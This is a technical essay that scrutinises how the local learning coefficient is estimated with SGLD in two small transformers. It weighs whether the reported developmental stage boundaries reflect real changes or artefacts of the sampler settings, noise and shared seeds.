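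The same change in the network could therefore appear as a falling stage, a rising stage or no stage, depending on the settings, even if they are held constant over training. The example uses invented curvatures, so it shows only that this is possible. Nobody has shown that anything like it happened in either transformer.

The cutoff affects how much we can infer from the falls that Hoogland and colleagues report. Flattening one direction lowers the estimate by at most 1/2. The fall of 1.57 in LM3 could therefore come from as few as four of 3.4 million directions, while the fall of 44.1 in LR4 requires at least 89 of about 52,000 (own calculation). A small change in the cutoff is much less likely to reverse the fall in LR4 than the one in LM3. But even a large fall doesn't establish that the loss became more degenerate, because directions that flatten from well above the cutoff to well below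 it lower the estimate without changing the LLC.

### Why the temperature changed

Lau and colleagues originally set $\beta = 1/\log n$, a value that Watanabe had derived, which gives $n\beta = n/\log n$. Hoogland and colleagues list 13 million samples for the language model, which would make $n\beta$ about 790,000, but they used 21.7.

Their reason is that when $n\beta$ is very large, noise in the gradient swamps the noise that SGLD adds on purpose. Each update multiplies the gradient by $\epsilon n\beta/2$, so a very large $n\beta$ requires a very small $\epsilon$ to keep the chain stable. The added noise has variance $\epsilon$, so it shrinks too. The gradient noise, which comes from computing the gradient on a small batch of data, doesn't shrink, and the sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains.

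Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced the dataset size $n$ in the formula with the batch size $m$, giving $n\beta = m/\log m$. This choice keeps the two kinds of noise in proportion. If individual examples have gradients with variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, the ratio of batch noise to intended noise is

$$\frac{\epsilon n\beta\,\sigma^2}{4}\cdot\frac{n\beta}{m}.$$

Stability limits the product $\epsilon n\beta$, so the ratio depends mostly on $n\beta/m$. In the language model, $n\beta/m$ is 0.22, but it would have been nearly 8,000 with the original formula (own calculation).

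The language model's value fits the new rule, since its batches contain 100 sequences and $100/\ln 100$ is 21.7. The regression model's batches contain 1,024 sequences, so the rule would give about 148, but the published value is 66.7. That number matches one of the settings in the grid of trial runs, so it apparently came from tuning.

A lower $n\beta$ also lets the chain reach much higher losses. Dividing the estimate by $n\beta$ gives the average excess loss of the sampled weights over the checkpoint. By step 40,000, the regression model's estimate had risen by about 170 since the start of training. If it started near zero, the sampled weights have a mean squared error about 2.6 higher than the checkpoint's. Training had reduced the loss by only 2.5 by then, so the average sampled network predicts about as badly as an untrained one. For the language model at step 6,500, the same calculation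 gives an excess of about 2.3, so the sampled weights have a higher average loss than the network had at step 900 (own calculation).

These estimates describe a broad region around each checkpoint, far from the limit of vanishing loss that defines the LLC. A quadratic approximation is unreliable at such distances, so the calculations in this section are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. With $n\beta = n/\log n$, an estimate of 170 would correspond to an excess loss of only about 0.002.

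Chen and Murfet (2025) argue in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that other temperatures are still valid, because Watanabe's theorem also covers $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$ for constants $\beta_0$ other than 1. But the theorem describes the limit in which both the dataset size $n$ and $n\beta$ grow. The batch-size rule keeps $n\beta$ at 21.7 for any number of samples, so adding data doesn't bring the estimate closer to that limit (own observation).

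### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet also interpret the temperature in another way. They treat the data as a table of probabilities, with contexts on one side and possible continuations on the other. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple components, splits this table into what they call modes. Each mode links some contexts to some continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. For certain two-token phrases, the singular value is the square root of the phrase's probability, so rare phrases are weak modes.

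They then remove all modes below some strength and ask whether the estimate changes. Suppose that everywhere the chains go, the removal changes the gradient of the loss by less than $A$ and the loss itself by less than $B$. For a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by no more than about

$$\frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/n\beta-M}+2n\beta B,$$

where $Q$ is a limit on the slope of the loss and $M$ a limit on its curvature. If this bound is small, the estimate can't distinguish the real data from the simplified data.

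Raising $n\beta$ makes the bound larger. Keeping the bound small then requires smaller $A$ and $B$, so we can remove only weaker modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature sets the resolution of the estimate. At a low $n\beta$, the estimate reflects only the strong patterns in the data, and as $n\beta$ rises, it begins to include rarer ones.

This can change which stages are marked. If a language model spends part of its training learning rare phrases, the LLC curve might show a stage at a high $n\beta$ but not at $n\beta = 21.7$. Two curves could then have different boundaries without either being wrong, because they would describe the network at different resolutions. Chen and Murfet note that earlier work on transformers had varied $\beta$ almost solely to choose settings.

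The theorem supports only part of this interpretation. Its upper limit on the difference can show that an estimate misses weak modes, but not that a higher $n\beta$ would reveal them. The theorem also requires $M$ to be below $\gamma/n\beta$, so the curvature in every direction must be below the cutoff. According to the quadratic formula, every direction would then contribute less than half of what it should (own calculation).

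Chen and Murfet used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ in recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, so this condition requires $M$ to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but the largest curvature in a trained image classifier with 270,000 parameters was about 150. They suggest halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$, which would raise the limit to 120, but accept that the condition fails if real curvatures are orders of magnitude higher. With the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, the limit is only 4.6 for their language model and 0.2 for their regression model.

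### Checkpoints that are not minima

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* treats the estimate as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not local minima.

Hoogland and colleagues defend the method by citing the stability of their own estimates under strong localization and two earlier results. Lau and colleagues recovered the correct values at weights found by ordinary training, which may not be exact minima, and Chen and colleagues obtained sensible results throughout training in the toy model. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights.

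Stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a strong enough pull stabilizes the estimate at any checkpoint. To see what remains of the problem, add a slope $g$ to the quadratic direction, so that the loss is $gw+\tfrac12hw^2$. Writing $c$ for the cutoff $\gamma/n\beta$, the contribution becomes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+c}\;-\;\frac{n\beta\,g^2}{h+c}\left(1-\frac{h}{2(h+c)}\right).$$

The second term is the error from sliding downhill, and it reduces to Cai's result when $h=0$. When $c$ is much larger than all the curvatures, the contributions add up to roughly

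$$\frac{1}{c}\Big(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H)-n\beta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks both parts by the same factor. Chains stop escaping and the estimates settle down, but the slope still accounts for the same share of the result. The rest is ordinary curvature, which the LLC was meant to improve on (own calculation).

The gradient can noticeably affect the estimate at the published settings. In the language model, a gradient of length 0.58 in flat directions lowers the estimate by 1.57, as much as the net fall in LM3. The regression model is more sensitive because its $n\beta$ is higher and its $\gamma$ lower. A gradient of length 0.1 lowers its estimate by 3.3, nearly the whole rise of 3.56 in LR5 (own calculation). The learning rate falls during LR5, which may let the network settle closer to a minimum. The gradient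 would then shrink, which could raise the estimate by about this much without any change in degeneracy. Recording the gradient of the full loss at each checkpoint would help test this explanation.

Chen and Murfet propose the loss on simplified data, containing only the modes that the network has already learned, as a candidate for the other function that Hoogland and colleagues had in mind. A checkpoint is more likely to be near a minimum of this loss than of the full one, because the modes still to be learned don't contribute to its gradient. Chen and Murfet say that this doesn't completely resolve the problem.

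Their proposal also makes a curve harder to interpret. The simplified loss changes as the network learns more modes, so points far apart on the curve may be LLCs of different functions. The argument is most convincing when the unlearned patterns have little effect on the gradient, which is less likely while the network is learning one of them. It therefore supports estimates at plateaus better than those in between, but locating a plateau also requires the estimates on either side of it.

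Another departure from the theory seems to matter less. The LLC is defined for losses that come from independent observations, but the transformers' loss includes predictions from overlapping parts of the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues compared estimates with and without the overlap at eight checkpoints of the regression model. The ranking was the same, and the values were nearly identical except at the final checkpoint. That checkpoint lies at the end of LR5, which is one more reason for caution about the small rise there.

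### Separating the effects

Two kinds of rerun would show whether these problems move the stage boundaries. The first doubles $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, halves $\epsilon$ and doubles the batch size. In the quadratic model, this leaves the cutoff, the step-size error and the time the chain takes to settle unchanged, but doubles the error from the slope. The gap between the original and rerun curves is then an estimate of the slope error at each checkpoint, although departures from a quadratic shape also contribute. If the gap is constant over training, the slope is not creating or moving boundaries.

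The second rerun changes only $\gamma$, which moves the cutoff. Lowering $\gamma$ from 100 to 4.3 would give the language model the same cutoff as the regression model. Flat directions would then need about 230 steps to begin to settle, so the current 200-step chains would have to be extended to perhaps 1,000 steps (own calculation). The weaker pull also makes escapes more likely, so the researcher would need to check the traces at every checkpoint. If LM3 became a rising stage in this rerun, each curve would still be correct for the directions it counts, and the researcher would have to state which range of curvatures the stages refer to.

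## How many samples the curve needs

To compare two curves made with different settings, we need to know how much a curve changes when we rerun the sampler with the same settings. This variation depends on the sample count, which can mean any of five numbers: the chains per checkpoint, the steps per chain, the burn-in length, the batch size, or the size of the dataset that the batches come from.

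Hoogland and colleagues used these settings:

| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 |
| Burn-in | none listed | 1,000 |
| Draws kept per checkpoint | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |
| Dataset size | 1 million | 1,048,576 |
| Compute for one curve | about 200 GPU-hours | up to 72 CPU-hours |

Their list of settings gives the size of the language model's dataset as 13 million, while the text gives 1 million lines. The difference hardly matters, because the 20 chains together use at most 400,000 sequences. They used fewer chains for the additional language-model runs but don't say how many, and a quarter as many would double the random noise.

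Sampling takes far more compute than training. If the language model's curve has a point every 100 training steps, as in most of Hoogland and colleagues' analysis, it needs 500 estimates of 4,000 sampling steps each. That is 40 times as many steps as the training run, and each estimate takes about 0.4 GPU-hours (own calculation). Hoogland and colleagues expect 100 to 10,000 draws to be enough for a model of any size. But Lau and colleagues found that larger deep linear networks tend to need smaller steps and therefore longer chains, so in practice the number of draws needed may not stay constant across model sizes.

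### Chain length and burn-in

Lau and colleagues recommend running each chain until the loss stops rising and using only the draws after that. They warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimated learning coefficient can be significantly too low. In their tests, they kept the last 10% of each chain.

The language model's chains settle well before their 200 steps end, but they have no burn-in, so the average includes the low losses from before they settle. In the quadratic model, this lowers the contribution of the flattest directions by about 5%, and of directions at the cutoff curvature of 4.6 by about 3%. With the regression model's burn-in, the contribution falls by only about 0.1% (own calculation).

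This error changes during training, along with the mix of flat and steep directions. If it grew from 3% to 4%, an estimate of 100 would fall by 1 unit, compared with a net fall of 1.57 in LM3. Discarding the first 50 draws of each chain would remove nearly all of this error.

### Batch size and dataset size

Hoogland and colleagues tested both data settings on the regression model, using 8 chains of 2,000 steps. In the first test, they kept the batch size at 1,024 and repeatedly doubled the dataset, from 1,024 sequences to 524,288. The estimates quickly leveled off as the dataset grew. The published curve uses twice the largest dataset they tested, so a shortage of data is unlikely to have affected it.

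Hitchcock and Hoogland restate a theorem by Watanabe that also supports this. It limits how much the estimate varies from one dataset to another, and the leading term of the limit on the variance is $\lambda\beta/2$. For an LLC of 170, this term gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 with the regression model's settings and about 2.5 with the original choice of $\beta = 1/\log n$ (own calculation). The theorem assumes a very large dataset and a model that can represent the true distribution, so these figures are only a rough guide.

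However, the dataset test's listed settings correspond to $\gamma = 133$, ten times the value used for the published curve (own calculation). The stronger pull leaves more of the shallow directions out of the estimate, which might depend more on the dataset if those directions were included.

In the second test, they kept the dataset at 1,048,576 sequences and increased the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192. This had a negligible effect on the estimates at all eight checkpoints. To save time, the estimator reuses the loss that the sampler computed for its gradient instead of computing the loss on the whole dataset. They checked this shortcut by measuring the loss on a fresh batch instead, which made no noticeable difference.

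These results don't carry over to the language model, whose batches contain only 100 sequences. The ratio $n\beta/m$, which controls how much batch noise adds to the sampler's intended noise, is more than three times higher for that model (own calculation). In the regression model, none of the eight checkpoints is near the boundary between LR4 and LR5 at step 320,000, because seven lie at or before step 121,212 and the last is at the end of training.

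The loss at the checkpoint should be estimated from more data than the loss at each draw. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimate this starting loss from a single batch, and taking more draws doesn't reduce the error this adds to the final estimate. If the losses of individual sequences had a standard deviation of 0.5, a single batch would add an error of about 1.1 to a language-model estimate (own calculation). Lau and colleagues' published procedure avoids this error by computing the starting loss on the whole dataset.

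### Two versions of the loss

The regression model's estimates with and without overlapping parts of sequences are directly relevant to LR5. The version without overlap picks a random context length for each sequence and scores only the prediction at that length. Hoogland and colleagues call its estimates "likelihood-based" and call estimates from the ordinary loss "loss-based".

If every length is equally likely, the two losses are the same when averaged over all possible data. The true LLC is then the same too, so any gap between the estimates must come from finite data or the sampler (own inference).

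The two versions ranked the eight checkpoints in the same order and differed clearly only at the final one. Hoogland and colleagues write in their plot's caption that the loss-based estimate is higher there, but in the text they write that the "sub-sequence-based" estimate is higher. In the plot, "subsequence" is the label for the likelihood-based version. They don't give a number for the gap.

The direction of this gap matters for LR5, where the loss-based curve rises by only 3.56. A likelihood-based curve might rise less, or not at all, if the loss-based estimate is the higher one, and might rise more if it is the lower one. Both possibilities assume that the gap opened during LR5, but the previous checkpoint with both estimates is almost 200,000 steps before that stage begins. The gap may instead have opened in LR4 and then stayed constant, in which case both curves would rise by the same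 amount in LR5. Computing both estimates at step 320,000 would help to distinguish these cases.

### Using one seed for every checkpoint

SGLD uses random numbers for its noise and for the order of its batches. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each checkpoint's estimate, so the chains receive the same noise and the same batches at every checkpoint. This gave a smoother curve than using different seeds, with the same overall shape. The difference was barely noticeable except late in training, where the logarithmic time axis squeezes the checkpoints together.

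The curve gets smoother because neighbouring checkpoints now have similar errors. Their weights are nearly the same, so the same noise pushes the chains along nearly the same paths. If one estimate is 4 units too high by chance, the next is probably about 4 units too high as well, and the difference between them is still accurate. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the errors at two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of

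$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With separate seeds, $\rho$ is about 0. With a shared seed, it should be close to 1 for neighbouring checkpoints and lower for distant ones, because the loss landscape around the weights changes during training.

Sharing the seed doesn't remove bias or random error. Errors from the step size, the slope of the loss or a missing burn-in have the same average size whichever seed the researcher uses. The random error changes slowly along the curve instead of jumping from point to point, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise, and the error can be mistaken for a real rise or fall.

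A shared seed also makes smoothing the curve afterwards less effective. Smoothing averages out the errors of neighbouring points when those errors are independent, as they are with separate seeds. A shared seed gives neighbours nearly the same error, so averaging them removes little of it.

### Noise compared with the size of each stage

The chains at a single checkpoint of the regression model differ widely, but their average is more stable. Hoogland and colleagues report that repeated estimates with different seeds have a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. Each estimate averages 10 chains, so if the chains are independent, single chains would have a standard deviation of about 13 (own calculation).

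The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller than 4.2, while the fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about three times 4.2. But the change over a stage is a difference between two estimates, so its noise depends on how similar their errors are. The table shows each change divided by the standard deviation of that difference, first for separate seeds and then for a shared seed with an assumed error correlation of 0.9 (own calculation).

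| Stage | Change in LLC estimate | Separate seeds (standard deviation 5.9) | Correlation of 0.9 (standard deviation 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | +21.4 | 3.6 | 11 |
| LR2 | +149 | 25 | 79 |
| LR3 | −12.3 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| LR4 | −44.1 | 7.4 | 23 |
| LR5 | +3.56 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Random noise can't plausibly explain LR2 or LR4, and is unlikely to explain LR1. The fall in LR3 is fairly convincing even if the errors are independent. The rise in LR5 could easily be noise if the errors at steps 320,000 and 500,000 are independent, and it would still be borderline with a correlation of 0.9. Hoogland and colleagues don't report the actual correlation. The figure of 4.2 is also an average over training, so the noise at those two steps may be higher or lower.

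### The missing figure for the language model

Hoogland and colleagues don't give a comparable standard deviation for the language model. They do say that its estimates are noisy late in training, so they draw no conclusions from signs that LM5 could be divided further. The fall of 1.57 in LM3 happens earlier, but it is small enough that even modest noise could matter. For the fall to be at least twice its own standard deviation, each estimate would need a standard deviation below about 0.55, assuming independent errors.

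It is unclear whether 4,000 draws are enough for that. Successive draws in a chain are close together, so they contain less information than independent draws. Under the quadratic model, the language model's 4,000 draws are equivalent to at least 200 independent ones, so an estimate of 100 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.7. The regression model's flat directions change much more slowly, so its 40,000 draws are equivalent to at least 80 independent ones, and the corresponding limit is about 1.1. The reported standard deviation is 4.2, almost four times that limit. If the language model's noise exceeded its limit by the same factor, its standard deviation would be about 2.7, well above the fall in LM3 (own calculation).

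This comparison is too rough to show that the LM3 dip is noise, especially since a shared seed would cancel part of the error. The benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland doesn't help either. They ran one chain on each of 100 different networks per size class, so the spread they report combines random noise with differences between networks.

Repeated estimates would provide the missing figure. A researcher could estimate the LLC at both step 6,500 and step 8,500 with each of 20 seeds, and record the change for each seed. The spread of the 20 changes would directly measure the noise in LM3's fall, including any reduction from sharing a seed. At 0.4 GPU-hours per estimate, this would take about 16 GPU-hours. The same test for LR5, at steps 320,000 and 500,000, would take about 15 CPU-hours (own calculation).

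The original chains may already contain much of this information. If each chain received the same noise and batches at both checkpoints, a researcher with the saved results could subtract one checkpoint's estimate from the other's within each chain, which would give 20 values for the change without new sampling. But if all the chains used the same batches as each other, they would share some of their error, and the spread of those values would understate the uncertainty in the change.

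Testing the boundaries requires more than the two endpoints. Repeating the curve from step 5,000 to step 10,000 would take about 20 GPU-hours per seed, so ten repeats would take about as many GPU-hours as the original curve. The researcher could apply the same plateau rule to each repeat and count how often both turning points appear. If they appeared in nearly every repeat, random noise would be an unlikely explanation for LM3, though a bias common to all the repeats could still explain it.

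## Whether the loss or other simple curves show the same boundaries

The training loss takes almost no compute to record and involves no sampler, localization or temperature. If the loss bends at the same steps as the LLC curve, sampler settings are unlikely to have produced those boundaries, but researchers could have found them without estimating the LLC. If the loss does not bend at a boundary, either the LLC curve contains information that the loss lacks or the boundary is an artefact.

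*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post by the team that found the stages, describes many of them as "hidden" from the loss. The post accompanied *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that the stage tables come from. The description doesn't cover every stage, so each boundary needs its own check.

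### The slope of the loss in each stage

The stage tables allow a rough check. The average slope of the loss over a stage is the change in loss divided by the change in the natural logarithm of the training step, where an increase of one unit multiplies the step count by about 2.7. The table also gives the slope of the LLC estimate (own calculation).

| Stage | Length in log time | Loss slope | Slope of LLC estimate |
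|---|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 1.98 | −0.62 | +11.4 |
| LM3 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −5.9 |
| LM4 | 0.69 | −0.58 | +12.4 |
| LM5 | 1.08 | −0.32 | +1.6 |
| LR2 | 3.69 | −0.60 | +40 |
| LR3 | 1.15 | −0.06 | −11 |
| LR4 | 0.93 | −0.05 | −47 |
| LR5 | 0.45 | −0.065 | +8 |

In the language model, the loss falls at nearly the same rate through LM2, LM3 and LM4, and rounding in the published figures could account for most of the differences. The average loss slope therefore doesn't show the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500, where the LLC estimate changes direction. The average slope roughly halves after step 17,000. This may be a real bend, but loss curves usually flatten during training, and a gradual slowdown would produce the same two averages.

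The regression model's loss slope becomes ten times shallower at step 40,000, so that boundary is easy to find without the LLC. The next boundary, at step 126,000, is hard to find without it, because the loss slopes of LR3 and LR4 are the same to within rounding, while the LLC estimate starts falling about four times as fast. At step 320,000 the loss slope steepens slightly. The learning rate is falling by then, which often lowers the loss by itself, so the change is weak evidence for a new stage.

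LM1 and LR1 start at step 0, which has no logarithm, so their slopes depend on which later step we measure from. LR1's slope is −0.05 from step 1 and no steeper than −0.14 from step 100. Both are far shallower than LR2's −0.60, so the loss falls faster against log step after step 1,000. LM1's slope is −0.34 from step 1 and about −1.1 from step 100. The first is shallower than LM2's slope and the second is steeper, so we can't tell from these averages whether the loss bends at step 900 (own calculation).

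The regression model provides better evidence for hidden stages than the language model does. Its last three stages account for less than 6% of the total fall in the loss, yet the LLC estimate falls by a third of its earlier rise during LR3 and LR4. The language model's two hidden boundaries both depend on the small dip in LM3, which may be no larger than the sampling noise.

Stage averages can also hide short features of the loss curve. Language models of this kind are known to show a small bump in the loss around the time they form induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The language model forms these heads during LM4. If its loss fell at a slope of −0.30 in the first half of that stage and −0.85 in the second, the average would still be about −0.58 (own calculation). A boundary that seems hidden in the table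 might therefore be visible in the full loss curve.

The researchers place LLC boundaries where the slope is close to zero, but this rule can't be used to find boundaries in a loss curve that keeps falling, because its slope is never zero. A fair comparison could smooth both curves in the same way and look for steps at which the loss falls unusually slowly compared with the steps on either side. An LLC boundary should be called hidden only if this search doesn't find it.

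### Components learned in sequence

Even where stages are real, they may have a simpler explanation than changes in degeneracy. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong made this objection below *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024). In this account, some abilities need several parts of a network to work together. Such an ability develops slowly while the parts are poor and quickly once they begin to fit together, which gives an S-shaped loss curve. If one ability depends on another, it appears later. The commenter argued that this explains the results completely, makes stronger predictions, and predicts phases that are only roughly discrete.

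A small example shows how the S-shape arises. Suppose a model must learn the matrix $ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1, and represents it as a product $xy^\top$ of two weight vectors. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes $x$ according to

$$\dot x = (b\cdot y)\,a-\lVert y\rVert^2x,$$

and changes $y$ in the corresponding way. In many dimensions, a random $y$ is almost perpendicular to $b$, so the first term is tiny at the start and $x$ mostly shrinks. The loss falls as the random starting guess fades, and then it levels off.

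Let $p$ be the component of $x$ along $a$, and $q$ the component of $y$ along $b$. While both are small, $\dot p\approx q$ and $\dot q\approx p$, so they grow exponentially. The loss barely changes until $pq$ is no longer negligible, then drops quickly and levels off as $pq$ approaches 1. If $p$ and $q$ both start at 0.01, they take about 4.6 units of time to approach 1, and most of the drop happens in the last one or two units (own calculation).

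The regression model's first two stages resemble this example, since the model learns to use the context only after it learns to predict without it. The objection is also plausible for the language model. Early on, that model doesn't use token positions, so it can learn little beyond which token tends to follow which. Once it uses positions, it can learn short phrases, and once a head attends to the previous token, the model can form induction heads.

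This account is hard to test with the total loss. The loss for a single component follows an S-shaped curve, but if a network learns hundreds of components at different times, their drops overlap and the total can be smooth. The account is therefore compatible with both a stepped and a smooth total loss. To test it, researchers would have to name the components in advance and measure a separate loss for each.

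One of the researchers who identified the stages replied that the theory had led to a less obvious prediction. In mid-2023, before the paper appeared, the researcher had used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays fairly constant while the LLC falls. The researcher counted one such stage in the language model and two in the regression model. This is the best answer to the objection, because a network that adds one component after another wouldn't obviously show any fall in the LLC.

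LR3 and LR4 fit the prediction well. LM3 does not, because the language model's loss falls as fast in LM3 as in the stages just before and after it (own calculation).

The commenter was not persuaded that the stages demonstrate a practical use for the theory because, in their view, almost any test for large changes in a network would detect the changes in the small transformer. Another participant defended a narrower use, in which researchers use the LLC to decide where in a training run to look. This works only if the run has a manageable number of distinct transitions. The commenter doubted that it would, and expected networks to learn the most important behaviours through many small changes that average out.

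The commenter also guessed that every known transition of this kind takes up more than about 5% of training, measured in log steps. Counting from step 1, LM3 takes up 2.5% and LR5 takes up 3.4%, while all the other stages exceed 6% (own calculation). LR5 might have been longer if training had continued, but LM3 has boundaries on both sides, so it is unusually short for a real transition if the guess is right. The guess is rough, and it is weaker evidence than a measurement of the noise would be.

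### Curvature and weight norm

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC estimates for the regression model with two simple measures of curvature and found that these measures miss three of the model's four boundaries. One is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which sums the curvatures. The other is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. In the LessWrong discussion, the researcher who defended the stages also said that the trace doesn't seem to reflect the change in LR4, where the LLC estimate falls by 44.1.

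This result shows that the regression model's LLC curve is not a rescaled copy of its Hessian trace. The curve could still reflect only curvature, because the trace and the LLC estimate weight directions very differently. At least in the quadratic model, each direction adds its full curvature to the trace but at most 1/2 to the estimate.

A few steep directions can dominate the trace and hide a change that is obvious in the LLC estimate. For example, flattening one direction from a curvature of 100 to 50 lowers the trace by 50, and flattening 50 directions from 1 to 0.1 lowers it by 45. With the regression model's sampler settings, the first change lowers the LLC estimate by only 0.001, and the second lowers it by 12.5, about as much as the whole of LR3 (own calculation).

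A stronger comparison would use the LLC estimate that the quadratic model predicts. A researcher would compute the Hessian's eigenvalues $h_i$ and add up the contributions of the corresponding directions. This sum gives steep directions the same limited weight as the actual LLC estimate does. If the sum had turning points at steps 40,000 and 320,000, ordinary curvature would be enough to explain those two boundaries. Otherwise, the actual estimate would have to reflect something else, such as the shape of the loss farther from the checkpoint, the slope at the checkpoint or an error from the step size.

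The regression model is small enough for this test. Its Hessian has about 2.7 billion entries, or 11 gigabytes in single precision. The language model's Hessian would have more than 11 trillion entries, so a researcher would have to approximate its spectrum (own calculation). Many eigenvalues may be negative at a checkpoint that isn't a minimum, and the sum is valid only if every $h_i$ is above $-\gamma/n\beta$, because otherwise the quadratic posterior doesn't exist.

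The weight norm, which is the length of the vector of all weights, takes even less compute, but it depends on how the network represents a function. For example, a model with two weights and the loss $(xy-1)^2$ has zero loss everywhere on the curve $xy=1$, and the LLC is 1/2 at every point of it. Moving from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1/3)$ raises the squared norm from 2 to about 9 and the Hessian trace from 4 to about 18 (own calculation). Someone tracking either measure would infer a development even though the LLC and the predictions stay the same.

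The norm of a single part of the network can be more informative. Many of the regression model's final layer-normalization weights, which scale the signals just before the output, shrink to zero during LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC estimate. A plot of these weights would have shown the change with very little computation. The researcher who replied to the objection granted that a simple measurement might match each stage, but argued that nobody would know in advance which of thousands of such measurements to trust. This is a good argument for using the LLC to find changes, which researchers can then check with the simpler measurement.

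### The path of the model's outputs

In the 2024 version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues used a second method to find stage boundaries, one that requires no LLC estimates. They recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, which turns training into a path through a very high-dimensional space. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most, and plotted the path along the top three. They called the method essential dynamics, after a technique for studying the motion of molecules.

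Hoogland and colleagues looked for sharp turns in the smoothed path and for places where it bends as if circling a fixed point. To find the latter, they drew the circle that best fits the path at each moment and traced its centre. Where the centre makes a sharp turn, the path is close to circular for a while. They plotted each pair of the three components and marked a point only if all three plots showed such a feature at the same time and at matching coordinates.

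| Boundary | Step in the LLC curve | Marked point in the path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2–LM3 | 6,500 | 7,000 | 8% later |
| LM4–LM5 | 17,000 | 17,700 | 4% later |
| LR1–LR2 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 150% later |
| LR2–LR3 | 40,000 | 34,500 | 14% earlier |
| LR3–LR4 | 126,000 | 106,100 | 16% earlier |
| LR4–LR5 | 320,000 | 168,900 | 47% earlier |

Both of the language model's marked points lie within 8% of an LLC boundary. Two points placed at random in log time between steps 100 and 50,000 would both land that close only about once in a hundred tries. In the regression model, two of the four marked points lie within about 16% of a boundary, and random points would do at least as well about once in eight tries (own calculation). These odds are rough because they depend on where we start counting and treat the points as randomly placed. They still suggest that luck could explain the agreement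 in the regression model but is an unlikely explanation for the language model.

The last marked point, at step 168,900, hardly matches a boundary. It is closer to the boundary at 126,000 than to the one at 320,000, and the caption of the 2024 paper's plot links only the first three points to boundaries. The language model has no marked points near steps 900 or 8,500.

The agreement near step 6,500 matters most because it concerns the start of LM3. An error in SGLD can't affect the model's outputs, so the marked point is independent evidence that the model's behaviour changes direction around then. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* interprets the language model's marked points as the model learning when the next token should start with a space and learning to continue repeated patterns. Neither interpretation explains why the LLC estimate falls in LM3. The path also has no marked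 point near step 8,500, so it doesn't confirm where the dip ends.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* also warns that some of these features may be artefacts of the projection, because a random walk produces similar curves. The reason is mathematical. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the position along the $k$-th principal component is close to a cosine,

$$\frac1k\cos(k\pi\tau),$$

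up to an overall scale, where $\tau$ runs from 0 at the first checkpoint to 1 at the last. The component's share of the total variance is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. The first three components therefore account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. In the language model, the shares were 56%, 15% and 7%, and in the regression model they were 65%, 8% and 5%.

Because of the close match, we can't treat the high share of variance in the first few components as evidence of a simple underlying process. The language model's outputs didn't necessarily wander at random, though, since other smooth paths can have similar shares.

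Requiring all three plots to agree gives some protection against false boundaries. In the idealized random walk, the plot of the first two components is a parabola, which bends most sharply at $\tau=1/2$. The plot of the second and third components also has a turning point there, and the centres of the two circles coincide. The rule rejects this false point only because the path in the plot of the first and third components is straight at $\tau=1/2$ and has no circle to fit (own calculation). With noisy data and smoothing, a slight bend in that plot might be enough for the rule to accept the point.

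To measure how often this happens, a researcher could simulate many smooth random paths with the same number of checkpoints and the same variance shares as the real path, then count the marked points that the full procedure finds in them. Shuffling the checkpoints wouldn't be a suitable control because it would destroy the smoothness that creates the artefacts.

The 2025 version leaves the trajectory analysis out of its main text and supports the boundaries with changes in the model's behaviour and structure. Anyone who cites the marked points to confirm the boundaries is therefore using evidence that the main argument no longer depends on.

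### Splitting the loss into parts

Another test that needs little compute is to track the loss on separate parts of the data. In the 2024 version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues suggest that at a stage boundary, parts of the model are at critical points for parts of the data, meaning points where the slope of the loss is zero. The loss on those parts of the data might then level off at a boundary even though the average loss over all the data keeps falling.

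The average loss can easily hide such a plateau. Suppose 1% of tokens can be predicted only by continuing a repeated pattern, and their average loss falls from 5 to 1 as the model learns to do this. This lowers the average loss over all tokens by 0.04, a tenth of its fall in LM4 (own calculation). A separate curve for those tokens would show the full drop of 4.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* shows a passage of text with each token coloured by how much its loss changed during a stage, red if the model came to predict it better and blue if worse. Such displays help to interpret a stage after the LLC curve has defined it. To test a stage boundary, we would need the loss of each group of tokens at every checkpoint.

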